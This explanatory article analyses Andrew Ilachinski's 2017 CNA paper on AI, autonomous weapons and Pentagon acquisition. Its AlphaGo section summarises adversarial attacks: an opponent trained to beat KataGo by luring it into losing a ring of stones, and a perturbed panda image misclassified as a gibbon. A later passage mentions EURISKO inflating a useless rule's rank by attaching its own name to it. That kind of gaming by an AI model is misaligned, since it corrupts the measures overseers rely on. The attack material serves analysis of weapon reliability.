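# Andrew Ilachinski's 2017 CNA paper "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy: Opportunities and Challenges"

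## What the paper is, whom it addressed and how it shortens the longer report

*Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy: Opportunities and Challenges* is a 28-page paper by Andrew Ilachinski about what artificial intelligence (AI) and self-directing weapons would require of the US Department of Defense (DOD). CNA, a not-for-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, published it in October 2017. Ilachinski argues that warfare is moving towards unmanned weapons that need less and less human direction, that private companies now develop most of the technology behind them, and that DOD is poorly prepared to buy, test or use the result. He identifies four gaps in its preparation: its buying process is far slower than commercial innovation; it underrates how unpredictable autonomous systems are; its engineers, programme managers and commanders have no agreed framework for discussing autonomy;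 and the people who design the machines work apart from those who plan how forces will use them. He recommends twelve studies in response.

The paper condenses Ilachinski's much longer report, *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, whose cover is dated January 2017. The two are easy to mix up because they share an author, a subject and whole pages of text. Below, the shorter one is "the October paper" and the longer one is "the January report".

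Ilachinski is a physicist. According to CNA's biographical page *Andrew Ilachinski*, he earned his doctorate at the State University of New York at Stony Brook and specialises in modelling complex adaptive systems, which have many parts that keep adjusting to one another. One of his main tools is the agent-based model, in which the programmer gives each simulated soldier or vehicle a few local rules and runs the simulation to see what the whole force does. CNA credits him with two of the earliest such models of land warfare. He has written two graduate textbooks and worked as CNA's field representative to the commander of the Pacific Fleet's electronic attack wing. At the time of the paper he was a principal research scientist.

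CNA's name comes from the initials of the Center for Naval Analyses, the Navy's research centre. CNA lists the Navy, DOD and "other sponsors" as clients for its analysis.

### Automated and autonomous systems

The October paper depends on a distinction between two kinds of machine. An automated system carries out responses that its designers scripted for situations they foresaw. In the January report, Ilachinski gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles. It acts without waiting for a human, but it has a small set of actions and works in a predictable setting.

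Ilachinski defines an autonomous system as one that composes and selects its own courses of action towards a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and its immediate surroundings. It must also respond to situations that nobody anticipated before deployment. He concludes that such a system is necessarily an artificially intelligent robot, so the difficulties of AI also apply to autonomous weapons. He also writes that these systems may "finally arrive", which means that DOD did not yet have any by his definition.

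DOD's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by what the human operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected ("human in the loop"). A supervised weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it ("on the loop"). A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no further human action ("out of the loop"). Ilachinski sets out all three classes in the January report but defines only the fully autonomous class in the October paper.

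These two approaches measure different things and can classify the same weapon differently. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over an area, looks for enemy radars and dives into one if it finds it. It needs no human after launch, so it seems to pass the directive's test for full autonomy. It is much less clear that it passes Ilachinski's, because its designers foresaw the situation it handles, finding and hitting a radar. He calls it the only possible exception to the rule that no weapon in service was fully autonomous. The distinction matters because his warnings about unpredictable behaviour concern machines that improvise, which a weapon need not do to kill without human approval.

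### The Third Offset strategy

The policy behind the paper was the Third Offset. An offset strategy is a set of peacetime policies that make up for an advantage held by a country's main rivals, usually by developing technology they lack. Ilachinski counts two earlier American offset strategies. President Eisenhower's administration adopted the first in the 1950s to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces and better geographical position in Europe. The second came in the 1970s and 1980s, after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, and produced precision-strike weapons, stealth aircraft and the military use of satellites such as GPS.

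Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, announced the third offset strategy in November 2014. It was meant to counter a shrinking American force and a shrinking technological lead with AI, human-machine collaboration and autonomous unmanned systems. Ilachinski stresses that DOD was supposed to rethink the technology together with its concepts of operations (descriptions of how a force will use a system in missions), not simply acquire new equipment.

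The January report has more on what this meant in practice. Ilachinski lists there the five building blocks that Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, named in 2015:

- autonomous systems built on deep learning
- joint human-machine decision-making
- aids such as exoskeletons and wearable electronics for individual soldiers
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles operating together
- semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber attack and jamming

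In the longer report, Ilachinski also gives DOD's planned spending of $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion for human-machine collaboration and teaming, $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic warfare, and $500 million for wargaming and trials of new concepts. The October paper omits these figures, so its readers learn that DOD had a strategy but not how much DOD planned to spend on it.

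The shorter paper also changes the history of the first offset. In the January report, the United States introduced tactical nuclear weapons to match Soviet numbers along the German border. The October paper omits those weapons and describes early computers and cybernetics leading to intercontinental missiles and better air defences. This connects Eisenhower to AI more smoothly, but leaves out the weapons that offset the Soviet numbers.

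Ilachinski argues that the third offset differs from the other two mainly in who develops the technology. DOD funded most of the earlier inventions. In the October paper's introduction, he writes that the new ones come "almost exclusively" from the commercial world. Later in the paper he says "mostly", which is the safer claim because he also credits DOD's own research agencies with an important role in fostering AI.

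### From January to October 2017

CNA records that it published the January report on 7 June 2017, some months after the cover date. In an accompanying press release, it promised specific actions to move the US military into the "robotic age". CNA also issued the executive summary of *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017) as a separate document.

Ilachinski was still revising the shorter version in September, since he mentions that month in a passage on computing power. The October paper has a clearance date of 16 October. CNA's two-page flyer, *AI, Robots, and Swarms: Opportunities and Challenges*, came next, with 19 October in its file name. The flyer combines the January report's main title with the October paper's subtitle, and it has the October paper's twelve recommendations instead of the January report's ten.

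CNA was opening a Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence in the same week. Breaking Defense's *'Landmark Event' In Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported on an event for the Center where Ilachinski spoke, and CNA's biography of him lists that article under 19 October. CNA formally announced the Center on its *Latest News* page on 20 October.

Ilachinski may have shortened his report for the Center's launch, but that is an inference from the dates, and the documents do not settle it. He does not mention the Center in the October paper, and CNA does not mention the paper in its announcement. The material and the Center were certainly connected by 19 October. The best evidence is the flyer, which lists Ilachinski and Larry Lewis as its two contacts and identifies Lewis as the Center's director. David Broyles, who approved both the January report and the October paper, also appears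 on the Center's team on CNA's *Our Mission* page.

### What Ilachinski kept, added and left out

In a note under the abstract, Ilachinski describes the October paper as an extended version of the January report's executive summary. The sizes fit that description. The October paper's extracted text is about 72,000 characters long, roughly one and a half times the summary's 46,000 and a tenth of the full report's 707,000.

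| Matter | In the January report | In the October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Six technical challenges | Summary | Kept nearly word for word |
| Four gaps | Summary | Kept nearly word for word |
| Recommended studies | Ten, in the summary | Twelve: nine nearly unchanged, one rewritten, two new |
| History of weapons and the three offsets | Offsets in the main text, not in the summary | Added as an introduction |
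| Comparison of Deep Blue and AlphaGo | Main text, not the summary | Added, with corrections |
| Growth of computing power | Main text, not the summary | Added, with the date moved forward |
| Three tenets and core thesis | Main text | Left out |
| Complex systems and swarm engineering | Two chapters, about 60 pages | Left out, apart from brief mentions |
| Detailed frameworks for autonomy | Main text, nearly 30 pages | Reduced to a few paragraphs |
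| Law of war and legal review | Main text | Left out |

The opening third of the October paper is not in the longer report's summary, but much of it comes from that report's main text, often in the same sentences. This includes the accounts of the offsets, of accelerating technology and of the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The recommendation on training data is new, but the main text already has a passage on how many labelled images a classifier needs and how hard it would be for DOD to obtain the equivalent. The material found in neither the summary nor the main text is mostly news from 2017, such as a poker program's defeat of leading professionals and China's declared goal of becoming the dominant AI power by 2030.

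Ilachinski also revised some of the text he reused. In the January report he wrote that AlphaGo's victory came less than a decade after Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The October paper corrects the interval, which was nineteen years, from 1997 to 2016. He had also written, wrongly, that AlphaGo does not search ahead through possible moves, and in October he describes it as looking ahead from a small selection of positions. He updated another passage only superficially. In November 2016 he wrote for the January report that the computing power $1,000 buys was about a decade away from matching a human brain's. In September 2017 he moved the marker for "now" forward but still put the gap at about a decade.

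The omissions do more to change how the argument reads. The January report opens with three tenets, which Ilachinski asks the reader to accept before the argument starts:

1. Affordable computing power may match the raw power of the human brain within 10 to 15 years.
2. AI confined to one kind of task already regularly outperforms people.
3. DOD is buying far fewer medium-sized and larger drones than before, down from 1,211 in fiscal year 2012 to 31 in 2017, for two reasons: the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had driven the earlier purchases, and industry had developed most of the technology.

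He argues in what he calls his core thesis that the three tenets together give military operations research an "enormous opportunity" to explain the new technology to DOD, act as an impartial bridge between the military and commercial laboratories, and devise new ways of measuring autonomous systems. (Operations research, CNA's specialty, is the mathematical and statistical study of how forces fight and how they might fight better.) The argument is loose, because a fall in drone purchases shows that demand dropped after two wars, and it takes several more steps to get from there to a need for analysts. The October paper omits the tenets and the thesis but keeps the recommendations that followed from them.

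The longer report's theoretical support for the claim that autonomous weapons will surprise their operators came from its chapters on complex adaptive systems and on robotic swarms, which are groups of robots whose joint behaviour arises from local interaction. The paper leaves out those chapters, so it relies mostly on AlphaGo to support the claim.

The October paper keeps an error but cuts the legal discussion that qualifies it. In a footnote copied from the January summary, Ilachinski writes that Directive 3000.09 "expressly prohibits" the use of lethal fully autonomous weapons. Much later in the January report, he explains that weapons outside the directive's ordinary limits can go ahead if two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve them, once before formal development and again before fielding. He concludes that developing such weapons is "not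 strictly forbidden". Someone who read only the October paper would think the directive bans these weapons, when it sets up a procedure for approving them.

Smaller traces of the copying remain throughout the text. The first recommendation depends on the Defense Innovation Unit-Experimental, which Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, and Ilachinski hopes that it "survives into the next administration". That made sense in January 2017, but by 16 October the next administration was almost nine months old and Carter had left office. Ilachinski also still describes the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons as due "sometime in 2017", when eleven weeks of the year remained.

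Other leftovers are mechanical. The paper refers readers to "the main text" for details of a diagram, although this is the main text. Six milestones on the computing chart are marked as "discussed later in this report", but several never come up again. One step of an explanation refers to the computing chart instead of the correct figure. The fourth gap starts in the middle of the third gap's paragraph, the footnotes begin at number 3, and the template's instruction "Click here to enter text" remains after the last recommendation. These errors don't affect the argument, but they suggest that nobody read the final version very carefully. They are also a reason to check any statement about the "current" state of affairs in the October paper against the date when Ilachinski first wrote it.

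### Intended readers and actual ones

In the January report, Ilachinski says he wants to show how operations research in general, and CNA in particular, can help the Navy and DOD move towards more autonomy. He also offers the report as a sourcebook and a starting point for analysts who want to study the subject. The contract number in its authority line has the Office of Naval Research's prefix, and its introduction highlights Navy projects, including a 2014 demonstration in which 13 unmanned boats escorted a crewed ship.

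The October paper has no such statement of purpose. Its standard disclaimer mentions a sponsor without naming one, and its public distribution is unlimited. Its content suggests that it is addressed to DOD as a whole, since the gaps it describes are DOD's and its last recommendation covers all the military services. Little about the Navy remains except a suggestion to work with the Naval Postgraduate School. Operations analysts are still included, as the people who would carry out the studies.

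The launch event gives some idea of the audience CNA had in mind that week. Breaking Defense quotes two other speakers, Shawn Steene, a senior force planner for emerging technologies in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and Joseph Horvath, who worked on unmanned systems in the Navy's Warfare Integration Division. Ilachinski told the gathering that DOD must change how it buys and manages weapons, because "You can't precertify where these systems are going to go." His remark summarizes the October paper's argument about buying and testing. But the article does not mention the paper, so the event shows whom he addressed in person and is only indirect evidence of whom he expected to read him.

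Judging only by its style, the short version was probably written for readers who know how DOD works but not how AI works. Ilachinski explains the rules of Go and what a neural network is, but he leaves out the January report's glossary and freely uses "T&E/V&V", the Pentagon's shorthand for testing and validation.

There is little evidence of who read the October paper, and it appears to have few citations of its own. CNA includes it in the Center's list of publications, next to the January report, but CNA's biography of Ilachinski lists only the January report under "recent publications". If his argument had influence in 2017 and after, that influence more likely came through the long report, the press coverage and his own talks.

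CNA also had a financial interest in the recommendations, because it earns its income from studies for the Navy and DOD, and Ilachinski tells DOD to commission studies. The CNA flyer puts this more directly, recommending that DOD "invest in research and analysis" on the twelve topics, with two CNA telephone numbers underneath. The Center's stated lines of work include concepts of operations, rapid procurement, testing and force integration, which closely match the gaps Ilachinski identifies and his recommendations. In the recommendation on modelling and simulation, he calls agent-based methods "particularly well suited" to the problem, with a supporting footnote that cites only works he wrote or co-wrote.

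CNA's interest in operations research is more reason to question the remedy it proposes than the problems it identifies. Ilachinski writes in the January report that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises DOD, had already made several of the same complaints in 2012. The board found that programme managers might not know how to specify software for autonomy, that testers had few measures for it, and that DOD had rushed unmanned systems into the field without time to refine concepts of operations. It also asked for a new framework to replace numbered levels of autonomy. The evidence for these gaps therefore doesn't come only from CNA. But the October paper offers much less support from outside the operations research profession for its claim that a programme of such research is the best response.

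## From AlphaGo to unpredictable weapons

Ilachinski's claim that DOD underrates how unpredictable autonomous systems are depends more than his other three on how AI works. His main evidence for it in the October paper is AlphaGo, a program that Google's DeepMind laboratory developed to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, when most AI experts had expected such a win to take another 15 to 20 years. Ilachinski reasons from that match to weapons in four steps:

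1. AlphaGo acquired its skill through training, with "no explicit programming" of its play.
2. Nobody, including its programmers, knows the rules by which it selects moves.
3. Military systems that use similar techniques are all but guaranteed to have the same property.
4. Such systems will therefore sometimes behave unpredictably.

Ilachinski is cautious about the last step at first, calling it an "ominous spectre", but three pages later he writes that AI is "fundamentally unpredictable". The earlier steps are mostly sound, although DeepMind's programmers did write AlphaGo's search and training procedures. The argument is weakest where it moves from nobody being able to explain a machine to nobody being able to predict it, because a machine that nobody can explain may still do the same thing every time.

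### How Deep Blue and AlphaGo chose their moves

Ilachinski contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue relied on an evaluation function, a formula that scores each board position. People wrote the formula by hand, with many thousands of adjustable values, and grandmasters later refined it. The program looked seven or eight moves ahead for each player and scored about 200 million positions a second.

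He argues that this method cannot work for Go, and it is easy to reconstruct his figures. Looking three moves ahead for each player means six turns. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250, so the number of positions is:

- Chess: 35^6, or about 1.8 billion
- Go: 250^6, or about 244 trillion

Ilachinski rounds these to 2 billion and 250 trillion. At Deep Blue's speed, the chess search takes nine seconds and the Go search two weeks.

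His phrase "brute force" is a bit loose, though. Seven moves by each side would be 35^14 positions, which would have taken Deep Blue about 650,000 years to search. Chess programs search that deep by abandoning a line as soon as they find a reply that refutes it. At best, this cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, 35^7, which Deep Blue could search in about five minutes. The same method applied to Go leaves 250^7 positions, which would take nearly ten years, so his conclusion holds.

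AlphaGo used two neural networks instead. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the desired outputs. One of AlphaGo's networks picked promising moves and the other judged how good a position was. DeepMind trained them on about 30 million moves from games between strong human players, then had AlphaGo play itself several million times. Because the networks narrowed the search, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Lee than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

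Deep Blue and AlphaGo differ less sharply than the October paper suggests. In the January report, Ilachinski wrote that Deep Blue had effectively determined its own final algorithm by playing several thousand games against itself. He dropped that sentence in October. The two systems still differ, because a chess player can read a hand-written formula term by term but can't read AlphaGo's unlabeled weights that way.

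### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Ilachinski uses one word for three things: behaviour that surprises an expert, behaviour that nobody can explain, and behaviour that nobody can test completely.

Ilachinski's evidence of surprise is the 37th move of the second game, after which, he says, Lee left the room for 15 minutes. (He also attributes the words "It's not a human move" to Lee, but Fan Hui, a professional player who was watching, said them.) He even says DOD will have entered the "Robotic Age" when a weapon stuns its operator as that move stunned Lee. But the move was strong, and AlphaGo was doing what DeepMind had built it to do. Someone who can't guess a much stronger player's next move can still predict who will win.

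Surprise doesn't require machine learning either. Ilachinski writes that a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue stunned Kasparov and that the cause was later revealed to be a programming error. He seems to have merged two events. The article he cites for Kasparov's reaction appeared in March 1996, but the suspected error occurred in the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won. In both cases, though, the surprise came from the program with the hand-written formula.

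Behaviour that nobody can explain is a different problem. AlphaGo's developers could inspect every weight, and a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, but they had no explanation of its moves short enough for a person to follow. Without such an explanation for a weapon's behaviour, it is hard to tell which new circumstances would change that behaviour. DOD would have to find out by testing, and it can't test every circumstance.

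The best evidence that this is dangerous also comes from Go, and was published after the October paper. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. This took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

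Amateurs could beat the opponent, but it beat KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring of stones. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. Further training against the attack did not remove the weakness. The obvious test, beating the best players, had not revealed this flaw, which showed up only when someone searched for it. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so ordinary play could never cover them all.

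The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but an enemy might not have that kind of access to a weapon. It would need a captured or stolen copy of the weapon's software, or a similar system to practise on. Practising on a similar system is realistic, because the attack on KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs without more training.

Ilachinski had described much the same weakness in the January report. After researchers changed a photograph of a panda in a way people could not see, an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Different networks tend to make the same mistakes, and he warned that an enemy could use them to blind an autonomous system. This evidence supports his conclusion much better than Lee's astonishment does, but the October paper leaves it out.

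The digital-rights group EFF (2018) shared the worry, calling the best systems trained by trial and error "particularly unpredictable". It advised militaries to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary could supply the input, until researchers better understood attacks of this kind. Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* uses AlphaGo as an example of how machines excel in controlled and simulated environments. A battlefield has no fixed board or complete list of legal moves, so autonomous weapons would, if anything, be harder to predict than AlphaGo.

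### Complex systems and inevitable accidents

The January report also gives a reason for unpredictability that doesn't depend on neural networks. Ilachinski classes autonomous vehicles as complex adaptive systems, whose parts interact nonlinearly, so a small change can have a disproportionately large effect. The behaviour of the whole is emergent, meaning no part has it and nobody can derive it directly from a list of the parts.

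His clearest example is a toy system called Rule 110. It is a row of cells, each on or off, and every cell updates at each step according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The cell turns off if all three cells are on, if all three are off, or if only the left neighbour is on. Otherwise it turns on. Mathematicians have proved that this rule can carry out any computation if the row starts in the right pattern. They have also proved that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, so for some questions about Rule 110 there is no shortcut to running it.

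Ilachinski's example of an undecidable question, whether a given pattern will eventually die out, is a poor one. The cell to the left of the leftmost "on" cell always turns on, so a finite pattern on an endless row never dies. Other questions about the rule are undecidable, so his general point still holds. But he concedes in a footnote that the proof strictly applies only to systems that can grow without limit, which drones cannot do.

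Rule 110 also undermines the AlphaGo inference. Its rule is fully visible and fits in two sentences, yet its long-run behaviour is unpredictable. Ilachinski says in the January report that an unpredictable system can still be explained. Evolutionary theory, for instance, explains the diversity of species without predicting which ones will appear. He advises modellers to spend less effort on predicting specific behaviour and more on the causes of whole classes of behaviour. This useful advice is missing from the October paper, where he treats opacity and unpredictability almost as one property.

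Ilachinski uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* to explain how surprises can lead to accidents. Perrow sorts systems by whether their parts interact in simple or complex ways and by how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, events happen fast, and operators cannot isolate a failed part and have little room to improvise. In systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for, and Perrow considers accidents "normal".

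One of his cases is a 1979 airliner crash in Chicago. An engine mounting tore away, which retracted part of the left wing's leading edge and disabled two warning systems. Investigators concluded that a qualified crew could have coped with any one of these three failures, but not with all three at a critical moment in the flight.

Ilachinski writes that autonomous weapons "inarguably" belong in Perrow's most dangerous class, but this is debatable because coupling is partly a design choice. A slow surveillance drone that its operator can recall has more slack than a swarm that fires within seconds. His conclusion that accidents will occur "over a long enough period of time" is also weak, since that is true of any machine with some chance of failing. DOD needs to know how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be, and Perrow's theory includes no numbers for either. The theory does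 give designers a reason to build in slack.

### Does better performance mean less understanding?

Ilachinski generalizes from AlphaGo's opacity to a "fundamental tradeoff" in which either an AI reaches a given level of performance or people can understand how it does so. He already knew of work that suggested otherwise. A footnote in the January report mentions an MIT method for training text-processing networks to give rationales for their classifications, but the October paper doesn't mention it.

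Later research on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, makes the either-or version hard to defend. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing itself, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between its internal representations and human chess concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players did not already have. Their method has four steps:

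1. They take a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some inferior lines that it considered, and record the activity of the network's units at each position.
2. They search for a concept vector, a list of numbers that gives a higher score to the activity along the preferred line than along the inferior ones. They favour vectors with few non-zero entries, which keeps each concept simple.
3. They keep a concept only if examples of it help another AI system to play such positions, and if it contains information that is absent from human games.
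4. They show examples to four top grandmasters and test whether the grandmasters find more of AlphaZero's moves than before.

In one example, most players would take a pawn with a rook and press their attack on the king. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage.

The grandmasters did better after the lessons, but four people is a very small sample. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the same work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wrote that the results "show" an improvement, but they used "suggest" in the 2025 version. The researchers also found it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned more from examples than from explanations.

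Even so, the researchers gained some understanding of a superhuman program without making it any weaker, and more research can add to that understanding. DOD would want something harder to get, a reliable reason for one particular decision, perhaps within seconds. Extracting a few concepts from a finished chess program doesn't provide that.

Ilachinski's position softened slightly. In a sequel to the January report, he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that it is "generally hard, if not impossible" to determine why an AI made a decision, and called work on self-explaining systems "nascent at best". He also gave brittleness and opacity equal weight. A superhuman Go program plays badly if someone adds one row to the board. For a weapon, brittleness is probably more urgent because it affects what the machine does when conditions change.

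### The list of demonstrations and the computing forecast

Besides AlphaGo, the October paper lists eleven other AI demonstrations from the preceding year or so, including human-level speech recognition, a program that beat some of the world's best poker players, and two networks that devised their own encryption. Ilachinski concludes that AI now routinely outperforms people at specific tasks, that its "thinking" is inaccessible, and that it is unpredictable.

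The list supports the first conclusion well and the second in places. It gives little support to the third, because every item is a success. The list of failures in the January report would have supported the third better, though Ilachinski admits that the systems on it are "only loosely AI-like". That list includes EURISKO, an early self-improving program that inflated the rank of a useless rule by adding its own name to it, and a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a lorry against a bright sky.

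One item on the October list is wrong. Ilachinski writes that a system in Houston reviewed "millions of mammograms" with 99 percent accuracy, 30 times faster than people. He cites a 2017 article by Patel and colleagues in the journal *Cancer*, whose title refers to natural language processing (software for handling text). The program extracted findings from the written mammogram and pathology reports of 543 patients and did not read X-ray images. Even for a program that did, 99 percent accuracy would mean little without more detail, because screening finds cancer in roughly five women per thousand, so a program that called every image normal would be right 99.5 percent of the time.

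His forecast that $1,000 would buy a human brain's raw computing power by about 2027 has held up better, depending on what counts as a computation. He put that power at 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. Multiplying the January report's figures for the brain, 10^10 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 connections each, by an assumed rate of about 100 signals per connection per second gives the same range.

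Nvidia launched its RTX 5080 graphics card in January 2025 at a list price of $999, without the computer around it. The result depends on the precision of the numbers it handles:

| What counts as an operation | Operations per second | Compared with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | About 5.6 × 10^13 | About 18 times too slow |
| 4-bit arithmetic | About 9 × 10^14 | Just short |
| 4-bit arithmetic, skipping zeros in suitable data | About 1.8 × 10^15 | Nearly twice as fast |

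By the most generous measure, the forecast came true about two years early, at the bottom of his range, but by the strictest it will probably miss. Ilachinski doesn't say which precision he means. He says that nothing magical happens when the curve crosses the line. The forecast also adds little to his case about weapons, since knowing a machine's raw speed doesn't help predict how it will behave.

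### AlphaGo Zero and the need for training data

Two days after the October paper's clearance, DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go with no human games at all. According to Breaking Defense, it took three days to learn what had taken AlphaGo more than half a year and over 100,000 human games, and then beat AlphaGo 100 times in a row. At CNA's event the next day, Ilachinski called the work "one of the landmark events in the century we are now in". (In his 2020 sequel he credits the 100 wins to AlphaZero after eight hours of self-play, apparently confusing the two programs.)

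The news was directly relevant to Recommendation 7, in which Ilachinski asks DOD to work out how much and what kind of data it would need to train military systems. He says recent government reports had barely addressed this question. As examples of the need for data, he cites AlphaGo, which learned from a very large set of human and machine-generated games, and the image classifiers in a 2014 competition, which trained on 1.2 million pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 categories.

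AlphaGo Zero didn't need the human games in Ilachinski's first example. It still needed millions of games, but it could generate them itself because the rules of Go are completely known and a computer can tell who won. Image classifiers still need people to collect and label pictures, because self-play can't teach a program what a particular missile launcher looks like under camouflage. In the January report, Ilachinski expected this work to be an "enormous undertaking" for DOD, since its systems would operate in very different environments from those of commercial AI. He also warned of hidden biases in the data, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist remarks from the people it talked to.

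So the recommendation was still sound but incomplete. For tasks such as manoeuvring or planning, DOD would also have to ask whether it could build a simulator accurate enough for a program to practise in, and whether it could define winning as clearly as the rules of Go do. If either the simulator or the definition was wrong, the program could learn to win in simulation but fail in the field.

A military task can have far fewer options than Go and still be harder to learn, if nobody can simulate it or say exactly what counts as success. Ilachinski came close to this point in 2020, when he described a meeting at which two academics told senior military leaders that a method like that of Pluribus, a poker program that had beaten five professionals, could easily be applied to military operations. He objected that they would first need suitable data and a rich enough model of the operations.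 This was much more careful than his claim in the October paper that AlphaGo's learning method might match or beat people at "anything easier than Go".

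## Buying and testing autonomous weapons

Two of Ilachinski's four gaps concern the period between an invention and its use in the field. In Gap 1 he argues that DOD buys technology too slowly to keep up with commercial AI. In Gap 2 he argues that DOD underrates how unpredictable autonomous systems are and can't test them to the standard its own policy sets. Fixing both problems is difficult because more testing usually delays delivery, and the October paper doesn't discuss how DOD should balance speed against testing.

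### Where the 91 and 81 months come from

Ilachinski writes that DOD takes an average of 91 months to get from an analysis of alternatives, which compares possible solutions to a military need, to initial operational capability, when the first units can use the system. Even information technology programmes, he writes, have averaged 81 months. He compares this with the rise of deep learning. Stanford researchers presented a paper in June 2009 showing how to train large neural networks on graphics chips, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 81 months later, in March 2016.

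The larger figure covers only major automated information systems, although the word "even" implies that it covers weapons or DOD's purchases in general. Ilachinski's source is the Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Policies and Procedures for the Acquisition of Information Technology* (2009), which took the figure from an analysis of 32 such systems. These programmes spent 14 months on the analysis of alternatives and 29 on an economic analysis, so nearly half the time had gone before development began. Getting from the decision to start development to something useful took another 48 months.

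Ilachinski gives no source for the 81 months, but the figure matches one that William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, used at about the same time. DefenceTalk's *Pentagon to Speed Up IT Procurement* quotes Lynn's figure as the average time an information technology programme took from first funding to operation. An official news story about a speech of his, *Battlefield Success Depends on Technology Development* (2009), gives it as more than six and a half years for "a Defense Department program", without specifying information technology. Both of Ilachinski's figures therefore probably describe the same kind of system, and the ten-month difference may only reflect different starting points.

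The October paper therefore has no figure for weapons, although a correct one would have supported its argument. In a June 2025 assessment, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years from their start to deliver even a first version.

The comparison with deep learning is weaker than it looks because AlphaGo's developers did not have to train soldiers, stock spare parts or protect the system from an enemy. Lynn's comparison with the iPhone was fairer because the iPhone was a finished product, which Apple took 24 months to conceive, develop, test and start selling. But Ilachinski's example does show the risk of fixing requirements early. If DOD had specified an image-recognition system in June 2009 and taken 81 months to deliver it, users would have received it in 2016 with a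 design that predated nearly all the advances that made deep learning useful.

### Why buying is slow, and Recommendation 1

The Defense Science Board blamed much of the delay on the number of offices that could stop a programme without being accountable for its success. The acquisition strategy for the Enhanced Polar System, a satellite communications programme, circulated in the Office of the Secretary of Defense for more than eight months. Officials then rejected it because the Air Force's approval was more than three months old.

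The board proposed a separate process for information technology, in which DOD would deliver useful software in releases that each took about 18 months or less, and test each release as it was built. New weapons with hardware that is difficult to develop would have stayed in the conventional process. A drone boat's hull might then take years to develop while its software changed every few months.

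The board also reviewed troubled programmes and found that the root causes were inexperienced senior leaders, inexperienced programme managers and a cumbersome process. It concluded that "lack of experience dominated", which suggests that a faster process would not be enough. Ilachinski cites the report for the delay but doesn't mention this finding.

Ilachinski's first recommendation is that operations analysts act as "go betweens" who explain military needs to commercial and academic researchers and explain the technology to DOD. He hopes they can work with the Naval Postgraduate School and through the Defense Innovation Unit-Experimental, DOD's Silicon Valley office. The office survived the change of administration, and DOD dropped "Experimental" from its name in 2018. Analysts could help a programme manager avoid asking for something that is impossible or already on sale. They couldn't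 shorten the 43 months of preliminary analysis, because they would have no authority over the offices that require it.

A go-between also can't settle disagreements over terms that industry and DOD both understand, yet the recommendation assumes that their main problem is failing to understand each other. Their most visible dispute in 2026 was over such terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

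### Delivery times and reforms since 2017

DOD created a separate process for software in 2020, under which programmes are expected to demonstrate something usable within a year of first committing money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the default for software in March 2025. In November 2025 he grouped related programmes under single executives with more power to trade off cost, speed and performance, and told them to prefer commercial products. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms* describes the year's changes as an overhaul. They go well beyond the "workarounds" that Ilachinski saw in 2017, and they resemble what the Defense Science Board asked for in 2009.

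There is less evidence of faster delivery. Defense One (2026) reported in September that a Pentagon official credited flexible contracts and online marketplaces with greatly shortening DOD's selection of AI vendors, which used to take months. But selecting a vendor is only one stage, and the official was assessing his own department. In a separate review of 24 business software programmes, GAO found that seven had reported delays since January 2023, ranging from 3 to 48 months with a median of 15. Those programmes handle administration, not combat, and most started before the latest reforms, so they can't show whether the reforms work. The first good test will be how long weapons programmes started after 2025 take to reach their users.

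### What Directive 3000.09 permits

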